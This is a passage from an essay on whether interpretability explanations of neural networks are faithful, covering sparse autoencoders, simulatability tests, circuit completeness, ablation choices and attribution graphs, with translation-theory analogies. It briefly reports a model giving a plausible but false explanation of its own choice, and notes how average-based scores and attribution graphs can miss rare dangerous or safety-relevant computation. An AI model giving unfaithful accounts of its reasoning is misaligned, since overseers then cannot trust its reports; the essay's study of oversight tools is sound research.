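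Their SAE scored 98.2 per cent. But they thought a more natural measure was the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the rewrite in place. That was 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as training compute increases. In the worked example, if it took ten times the compute to bring the loss from 2.2 down to 2.0, then a rewrite that scores 95 per cent loses all the improvement from the last nine-tenths of the compute.

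Another weakness is that SAEs with nearly the same effect on a model's later layers can contain very different features, which a person would interpret quite differently. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from between 5 million and 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million. They then paired the features of the smaller runs one to one with those of the largest. For one common type of SAE, only 2 per cent of the features matched strictly at 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent at 50 million. Scarce data can't be the whole reason, because earlier studies they cite found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn different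 features.

Training an SAE directly for its effect does not solve this. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), SAEs trained to preserve the network's predictions had losses comparable to those of other SAEs but did notably worse on several tests of their features, including whether a researcher can use them to change one attribute of a thing without changing its others. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) let training move the dictionary vectors only slightly from random values. These SAEs matched fully trained SAEs of a standard type on loss, and sometimes beat them.

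In the extreme case, a dictionary could meet this criterion perfectly and explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation. A single entry would then reproduce each activation perfectly, but the dictionary would have no structure worth reading. The criterion also doesn't test the labels. The later layers receive the vector that someone has labelled "Texas", not the word itself, so swapping all the labels at random would not change loss recovered.

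An average over ordinary text can also miss what an overseer most wants to find. Suppose a network does something dangerous on one token in 10,000, and the rewrite omits the cause. If this adds 5 to the loss on each such token, the average loss would rise by 0.0005, and the score in the worked example would fall by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

A bad score is more informative than a good one. If the network's predictions get much worse when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, the features leave out something the network uses. *SAEBench* accordingly calls the tradeoff between accurate reconstruction and using few features "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

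### When the reader is a person

Researchers can test whether an explanation meant for people helps them predict what the network will do when the input changes. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A predictor, either a person or another model, sees an input, the network's answer and a changed input, and guesses the network's new answer. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the explanation. If the second guesses are more accurate, the explanation was useful.

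An early study by Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to explanations that language models write of their own answers, but it measured the predictor's accuracy only with the explanation. Without a record of guesses made without the explanation, we can't tell how much the explanation helped. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use an example from Chen and colleagues to show another difficulty. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The predictor must then guess whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a good explanation of the first answer helps little, because the predictor also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

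Mayne and colleagues therefore took their changed inputs from real data. They used seven datasets, most of them tables of people described by features such as age, occupation or blood pressure, and paired each case with another that differed in at most two features. A model might say, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explain why, and the predictor would guess its answer for a similar patient of a different age. They tested the explanations of 18 models on 7,000 such pairs. Five models, some of them also among the 18, served as predictors. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

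$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error and the gain is 30 per cent.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent. The test also exposed some explanations that were plausible but false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and said that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved, although the numbers were still equal. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors. Mayne and colleagues warn that their gain is an average and may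 not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

One comparison by Mayne and colleagues makes it hard to treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness to inner steps. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 models. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a different network, so most of what helped the predictors must have been a sensible account of why someone might give that answer. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining difference, which they attribute to a model's privileged knowledge of itself.

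*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to tools that read activations, rather than to models' own explanations. The researchers first collected odd behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)` and answered that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

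The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools: an SAE with labelled features, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that describes an activation in prose, or an activation oracle trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the predictor rated an edit that mattered above one that did not, where guessing would score 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, it scored 0.814 with no tool, 0.812 with the SAE, 0.810 with the oracle and 0.808 with the NLA. More tool calls and better prompts did not help.

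The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at 479 edits that changed the behaviour and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. Sometimes the text was misleading. For example, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's text at that point was about famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

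This result does not show that the tools are unfaithful. The predictor could already read the whole conversation, so a true description that added nothing to it would not have improved the predictions. A tool may also describe an activation correctly without revealing what caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid interventions, since a predictor who could intervene would be running the experiment, and they note that the same kinds of tools have helped investigators find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Their result does show that these tools add little when the cause is some detail of an ordinary prompt. But predictive gain is neither sufficient nor necessary for faithfulness, because another network's explanation can produce most of the gain and an accurate explanation can produce none.

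### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition shows how much two computations can differ while giving the same answers. In this task, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers. They focused on networks that placed the numbers around a circle, and concluded that these networks used two different methods to add them.

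The clock method adds the two angles and gets the answer from their sum. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, because $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. An attention module can do this multiplication.

The pizza method instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a dial of twelve, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. Both pairs add up to 4 on the dial, and both midpoints are on the line through 2, the centre and 8. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily. The method is weak when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines cross. The networks compensate by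 using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

In both cases the network gives a score to each possible answer $c$ and chooses the highest. For inputs $a$ and $b$ on a single circle, the scores are approximately

$$S_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad S_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers. Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct sum, and both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy. Someone who mistook a pizza network for a clock network would therefore predict all its answers correctly. So would someone who knew only that it could add.

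Comparing scores distinguishes the two methods better than comparing answers. Unlike the clock score, the pizza score is smaller when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a network they believed used the pizza method, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the circle's scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent. Anyone who claims that an explanation produces the same outputs as the network should specify whether they mean the same answers or the same scores.

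The methods also behave differently when someone changes the network. With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it failed completely for certain distances between $a$ and $b$. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. We could have predicted this from an explanation that had the steps right, but not from one that only matched the intact network's answers.

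Later researchers have disputed whether these networks use different methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied the models that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle and examined the shape that each group's activations make over all inputs, rather than examining neurons one at a time. In the supposed clock network they found the same filled disc as in the pizza network. The two designs were also nearly indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks, and they conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes one abstract algorithm to both designs, with differences at a lower level.

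If they are right, Zhong and colleagues' networks are a poor example of two different algorithms at work. But the two formulas still give the same answers by different routes, so having the same effect is not enough to make an explanation faithful. The networks' answers were also identical, so both sides of the dispute had to argue from scores and activations instead.

### Can anyone measure an equivalent effect?

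Translation theorists have made similar complaints about Nida's principle. The textbook *Introducing Translation Studies* reports that Raymond van den Broeck and Robert Larose thought equivalent effect impossible. They asked how anyone could measure the effect, whose response should count, and how a text could produce the same response in two cultures and periods. Peter Newmark called success at achieving equivalent effect "illusory". No modern English reader of Homer will respond as Greeks did when they heard the poems performed. Even Nida admits that we can't always be sure how the original audience responded.

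Much of this objection disappears when the rest of the network takes the place of the reader. A researcher can run the same later layers on the original activation and on the rewrite, and compare the results exactly, because the first run doesn't affect the second. A translator can't do this with a Greek audience, because people who had heard the original *Iliad* would remember it when they heard the translation.

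When the reader is a person or a separate model, an explanation's effect can depend on which person or model reads it. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their test with other predictors, keeping the network and the tool the same. The NLA's descriptions made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.8, but they lowered the score of Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro from 0.793 to 0.654. Mayne and colleagues average over five predictors, which makes their result less dependent on any one of them, but the effect on a particular overseer may differ from that average. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests human users as well as models, and treats simulatability as a measure of an explanation's usefulness.

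Other critics think equivalent effect is sometimes the wrong aim even where a translator could achieve it. Newmark asked whether readers are "to be handed everything on a plate". According to *Introducing Translation Studies*, he distinguished communicative translation, which seeks a similar effect, from semantic translation, which stays as close to the exact meaning of the source as the new language allows. He recommended communicative translation for most texts, such as the German sign *bissiger Hund*, which should become "beware of the dog!" rather than "dog that bites!" He wanted semantic translation for serious literature and important political statements.

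Qian Hu objected that the most natural wording can add an effect that the original lacks. The ordinary Chinese words for "animal", "vegetable", "mineral" and "monster" all contain the character *wù*, "object", so a translator who uses them links the words in a way the English doesn't. Edwin Gentzler objected to the motive behind dynamic equivalence, which he thought served to convert readers to Protestant Christianity, whatever their own culture. The same worry applies to AI, because a developer who needs a regulator's approval has a reason to judge explanations by whether they reassure the regulator.

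Nida's defenders can answer some of these objections. Translators do adapt customs without causing scandal. In an Arabic *Harry Potter*, for example, a kiss on the cheek becomes a wave and a goodbye. *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996) replies to Newmark that dynamic equivalence need not mean making things easy for the reader. The paper would let translators adapt more freely than Nida does, but it holds that dynamic equivalence should not be the only proper method, and that the emphasis should vary with the type of text and the purpose of the translation.

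That defence is sensible, but it concedes that equivalent effect is not always enough. A programmer who only wants Gemma to stop misreading `randomNum` can rename the parameters without an account of the activations, just as a visitor at the gate needs only "beware of the dog". But an engineer who plans to remove part of a network that adds numbers needs to know which method it uses, because the pizza method fails for some pairs of numbers where the clock method would still work.

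## How much may an explanation leave out?

Even a small language model like GPT-2 Small has more than 100 million weights. An explanation that mentioned all of them would be no easier to follow than the network itself, so every useful explanation is an abridgement. An abridged *Les Misérables* can leave out Hugo's long account of Waterloo and readers will still follow Jean Valjean's story, but leaving out the bishop who lets Valjean keep the stolen silver would distort the book, because so much of what Valjean does later depends on that scene. An abridger therefore has to know which parts depend on which.

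Researchers who reduce a network to a circuit face the same problem as an editor abridging a novel, though the comparison is not theirs. Unlike the editor, they can test their omissions by running the circuit and seeing what it does.

### A circuit of 26 heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made what was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt yet to explain a language model's natural behaviour from input to output. They studied the task that Asiaee later used, in which GPT-2 Small has to finish the sentence about Mary, John and the store by naming the person who received the drink, "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name to the other 99.3 per cent of the time.

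They measured the strength of this preference by the logit difference. A logit is the score a network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. "Mary" scored 3.56 higher than "John" on average, which makes "Mary" about $e^{3.56}$, or 35, times as likely.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the model's attention heads do much the same. They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced what the head sent directly to the output with what it sent on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, they concluded that the head's direct contribution to the output was important.

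This led them to three "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They then looked for what made these heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and found four more heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Those four rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition and pass on the position where "John" first appeared. Two other heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these limit the model's loss when it is wrong.

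The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, each included only at the positions in the sentence where it seemed to matter. To test it, the researchers ablated every other head, replacing its activation with an average over prompts with three unrelated names. The average erases which names are in the prompt but preserves the information that a name should come next. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so it recovered 87 per cent of the behaviour.

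The explanation also predicted that repeating the right name would cause errors, since the model is supposed to rule out repeated names. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary between the trip to the store and John's gift, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4 per cent of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

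### Completeness and minimality

The researchers ablated all the name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the same function. They identified the eight most influential of these heads and called them backup name movers. They guess that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

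Removing part of a network can change what the rest of it does. A circuit may therefore reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly and still omit parts that the network would use under other conditions.

Wang and colleagues designed their test of completeness to catch this. Let $M$ be the full network, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit difference. Faithfulness, in their sense, requires only that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ be small. Completeness requires that

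$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

be small for every set $K$ of parts of the circuit, where $C \setminus K$ and $M \setminus K$ are the circuit and the network after ablating those parts in both. In other words, the two should behave alike when intact and continue to do so after the same damage.

Suppose a network contains two identical sub-circuits, A and B, either of which can produce the answer alone. An explanation that mentions only A is perfectly faithful. But if we remove A from both the explanation and the network, the explanation has nothing left while the network still answers correctly using B, which shows that the explanation left B out.

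The backup heads produced the same kind of gap in practice. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that push against the answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. The smaller circuit would be the better explanation on faithfulness alone, but when they removed the same classes of heads from it and from the model, the model did much better.

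The larger circuit passed this version of the test but not every version, so it is incomplete by the researchers' own test. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets $K$, so the researchers had to sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. But when the researchers built $K$ one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most, the gaps reached 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference (the match with the earlier 87 per cent is a coincidence). These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not make sense of them.

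Their remaining test, minimality, checks for padding. For every part $v$ of the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other parts such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. In the example with A and B, removing a piece of A from an explanation that lists both changes nothing, since B still works. If we first remove B, the piece turns out to be essential. All 26 heads passed, but the bar was low, and some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

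Researchers still use this task, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a finding that circuits for the task need more components in larger models, even when the underlying algorithm is the same. So a complete list of parts can get longer as networks grow, even though the same three-step account still describes what the parts do.

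### The method of removal affects the score

The 87 per cent figure depends on how the researchers removed the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other methods that seemed just as reasonable. The score rose substantially when they ablated the connections between heads rather than whole heads. It fell when they took replacement values from single prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position in the sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit's output favoured "Mary" over "John" by more than the whole model's did, and others gave scores below zero, meaning that it favoured "John".

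The score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full network's. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Averaging first gives the circuit a perfect score, even though its logit difference is wrong on both prompts. The real circuit also had a respectable average, but the middle half of its scores on individual prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points.

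According to Miller and colleagues, whether a connection belongs in a circuit can depend on the method of ablation, even when the measurements are careful. They examined a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that activation with zero removes information the network needs, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, because the value is identical. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had found that three automatic methods for discovering circuits fell short on this network, but they had used values from other inputs to find the circuits and then compared them with the circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the matching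 circuit as the standard, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." In the Mary and John example, a researcher who ablates with zeros is studying how the model comes to produce a name at all, whereas one who ablates with averages takes that for granted and studies how the model chooses the name. An abridger of Hugo makes a similar choice, and can leave out who Napoleon was for French adults but perhaps not for foreign schoolchildren. A circuit's score means little unless the researcher also says what the explanation takes for granted.

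Benchmarks have responded by fixing some of these choices. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, supply a set of prompts, each paired with a fixed alternative input that provides the replacement activations. They score a circuit by

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. They also separate two aims that other researchers had confused. Some want to find the parts that help a network do a task, and others want every part that affects how it does it. A circuit that omits the heads working against the right answer might score 1.2, which is good for someone with the former aim and bad for someone with the latter. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures,

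$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the network's connections. High values of CPR are good, and so are low values of CMD. In practice they approximate both from ten sizes between 0.1 per cent and the whole network.

This stops researchers from reporting only the size at which their method looks best. But half of each measure comes from circuits with more than half of the network's connections, which would hardly count as explanations. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describe a competition that used the same measures and had rules for comparing the sizes of circuits made from different kinds of parts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a better tradeoff between size and faithfulness when a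 circuit may include a connection at one position in a sentence and omit it at another.

Common rules make methods comparable, but they don't guarantee that the chosen alternative inputs are the right ones. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs largely define the task. For example, if the alternative prompt replaces one name with a random name, the network only has to prefer the correct name to a random one.

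### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues explained a model's behaviour over thousands of similar sentences. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain one prompt at a time and mark the places where their explanation is incomplete. The Dallas and Texas example uses their method.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded easy ones.

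That is too inaccurate to explain the original, so for each prompt they add error nodes, which supply the difference between the MLP's actual output and the features' prediction of it. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values from the original run. The result matches the original's output exactly. But as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, it matches only on that prompt, because the error terms are computed for that prompt.

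An attribution graph shows how tokens, features and error nodes contribute to one another and to the output. A feature $s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to a later feature $t$, where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. With attention fixed, these contributions add up exactly to $t$'s input. Error nodes contribute to other nodes but receive no contributions, because the method can't trace where they came from.

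Two scores, as defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), measure how much of a graph is explained. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node.

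A high replacement score is harder to reach than a high completeness score because gaps accumulate along a path. If 80 per cent of the input is explained at each step, about $0.8^n$ of the influence is still explained after $n$ steps. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, completeness was nearly as high, at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. Path lengths can account for most of the difference in replacement. On another prompt, the average path took 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. Those lengths would give replacement scores of about $0.8^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$.

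A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it, and nodes they remove then count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, they give four versions:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds about 0.4 percentage points of completeness per node, while going from 137 to 236 adds only about 0.04. Ameisen and colleagues use the 55-node setting by default, which seems sensible for someone who wants the main parts of the computation. But the score measures influence on this output, and a node with little influence here could matter a lot on another prompt.

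Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one obvious failure, the prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had identified the request as one to refuse.

### What simplicity costs

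The features themselves also involve a choice between completeness and simplicity. Training an SAE or a transcoder minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \times \text{feature activity},$$

where the researcher picks $\lambda$. A higher value makes fewer features active on each token but increases the error. Plotting the error against the number of active features for different values of $\lambda$ gives a curve, and one SAE is better than another if it has less error with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5 per cent with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, their largest had an error of 21.7 per cent with 235.

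Larger dictionaries improve this tradeoff, but partly by making features more specific. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce the word "during". They tried twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, and no feature was active on all of them. Counting active features can therefore make an explanation look simple even though it splits one idea across many features.

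Description length is a better measure of simplicity. It is the number of bits needed to write an explanation down so that someone else could reconstruct it. The 18-layer model's transcoder has 10 million features, and specifying which 88 are active takes

$$\log_2 \binom{10{,}000{,}000}{88} \approx 1{,}600 \text{ bits},$$

even before giving their strengths or describing the features. This also deals with the absurd dictionary that has a separate entry for every possible activation. Only one entry is ever active, so by the usual count nothing could be simpler. But with $2^{1000}$ entries, identifying the right one takes 1,000 bits, and describing the dictionary would take vastly more.

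Miller and colleagues cite a proposal that an ideal circuit should offer the best available combination of faithfulness, completeness and short description. Without the last requirement, the whole network would always be the best choice. A common way to combine accuracy and length is to add the bits needed to state the explanation to the bits needed to list its exceptions. If an explanation is wrong on 10 prompts out of 1,000, identifying those 10 takes about 78 bits, so a refinement that removes the errors is worth adding only if it takes fewer than 78 bits to state. If it is wrong on 10,000 prompts out of a million, the error rate is the same but the list takes about 81,000 bits, so a much longer refinement can be worth adding. How much detail to include thus depends on how many cases the explanation has to cover. This method counts all exceptions equally, although some may matter more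 to an overseer than others.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write programs that take a network's weights and calculate a proven worst-case lower bound on its accuracy. The proof is shorter when the program needs fewer operations.

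Without an explanation, the only way to prove how accurate the network is is to run it on all 16.8 million inputs. This takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average. A proof that uses part of the explanation, such as the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. A proof that uses more of the explanation takes about 2 million operations and guarantees at least 70.2 per cent. Making the proof four million times shorter lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but making it another 16 times shorter lowered it by 25.

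The guarantee weakens because the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, the positions of the numbers slightly affect attention. When Gross and colleagues ablated that effect, accuracy stayed the same, so by the usual standard an explanation can ignore it. But a short proof can't cover every way the effect might combine with other omitted details, so it has to assume the most harmful combination. Small errors in several parts of the network can then add up until the proof guarantees almost nothing.

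A bound of 70.2 per cent means that an overseer could safely conclude, from the explanation and a short calculation, that the network gets at least that share of answers right. The true share may be higher. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) favours these proofs because they assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. They are the strictest test discussed so far of what an explanation leaves out, but they need a precise definition of good performance, and the networks in these experiments perform only very simple tasks.

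### Making the source easier to explain

Researchers can also change the network instead of the explanation. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so an explanation has less to leave out.

One of these models, trained on Python code, has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the text. The researchers checked that this small circuit works when the rest of the model is ablated, and that the model fails at the task without it. Across their set of tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times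 smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

Sparse models have a parallel in Simplified Technical English, which writers of aircraft maintenance manuals often use. It limits them to approved words, each with one permitted meaning as far as possible. This makes the manuals easier to understand and translate, but nobody could write *Les Misérables* that way. Similarly, making a model's weights sparser at a given size makes it less capable, and matching an ordinary model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. The researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. Their attempts to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones are preliminary, so for now sparse models are of little help to someone overseeing an ordinary model.

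### Declared and hidden omissions

Anyone explaining a neural network has to leave something out, but they can mark the gaps. An error node marks where something is missing, while an overall score for a circuit indicates only that something is. Thomas Bowdler's *Family Shakespeare* (1818) had the same limitation as the overall score. He warned on the title page that he had left out words unsuitable for reading aloud in a family, which was honest, but someone reading a particular scene could not tell whether a line was missing from it. An ellipsis is more helpful because it shows where the gap is.

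Some omissions don't show up in the scores. In all their tests, Wang and colleagues left the model's MLPs running. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on parts that the explanation doesn't cover to recover 87 per cent of the behaviour, as Wang and colleagues disclose.

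Attribution graphs have a similar gap, because they take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. No error node marks the gap, and the completeness score doesn't fall. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may answer a question partly because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

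A cross-layer transcoder can even score better by leaving out steps of the model's computation. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of features for the city and the country reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version merged the repeated steps, so its graph was shorter and easier to read. If the original model contains that chain, the shorter graph misdescribes it, and nothing in the graph shows that steps are missing.

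The diagrams most readers see are simpler still, with features grouped by hand into a few labelled boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calculates completeness and replacement scores for such simplified graphs. This is an improvement because the scores then apply to the explanation people read.

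If an explanation states what it leaves out, an overseer can ask for more research or restrict what the model may do, but they won't know to do so if the gap is hidden. Lindsey and colleagues think their method would quite likely miss computation that matters for safety, so they say that finding nothing wrong should count as only modest evidence that a model is safe.

Interventions can expose some hidden omissions because two systems that behave alike when intact may respond differently to the same change. Wang and colleagues' completeness test works for the same reason. Ameisen and colleagues studied an error-corrected replacement model whose outputs were identical to the original model's. They altered features in the replacement and made the corresponding changes in the original. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that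 they point in the same direction. Over more layers, the effects diverged much more.

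## Should an explanation use the reader's concepts or the network's?

In an 1813 lecture in Berlin, the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher argued that a translator has only two real options: either leave the author in peace as far as possible and move the reader towards the author, or leave the reader in peace and move the author towards the reader. He preferred to move the reader, and warned that if a translator mixed the two methods, author and reader might miss each other completely.

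The translation scholar Lawrence Venuti later used "domestication" for moving the author towards the reader and "foreignization" for moving the reader towards the author. Phillips domesticated Paul by turning the holy kiss into a handshake. A translator of *Anna Karenina* who keeps "Anna Arkadyevna" foreignizes Tolstoy a little, because English readers have to learn how Russians address one another.

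In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Venuti complained that English-language publishers and reviewers want translations to read as if they had been written in English. Readers of such a translation mistake one translator's interpretation, adjusted to the readers' own culture, for the author's own writing. The more fluent the translation, the harder it is to notice the translator's choices. Venuti therefore wanted translators to leave signs of foreignness in the text, for ethical as well as stylistic reasons.

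Other scholars were not convinced. Anthony Pym pointed out that publishers in countries such as Brazil and France like fluent translations too, and he doubted that translators would change much by refusing to write them. Odd wording can also mislead readers, and it can put off everyone except the highly educated. Richard Burton's *Arabian Nights* is full of strange, literal English, and Tarek Shamma argued that it confirmed Victorian readers' belief that Arabs were exotic.

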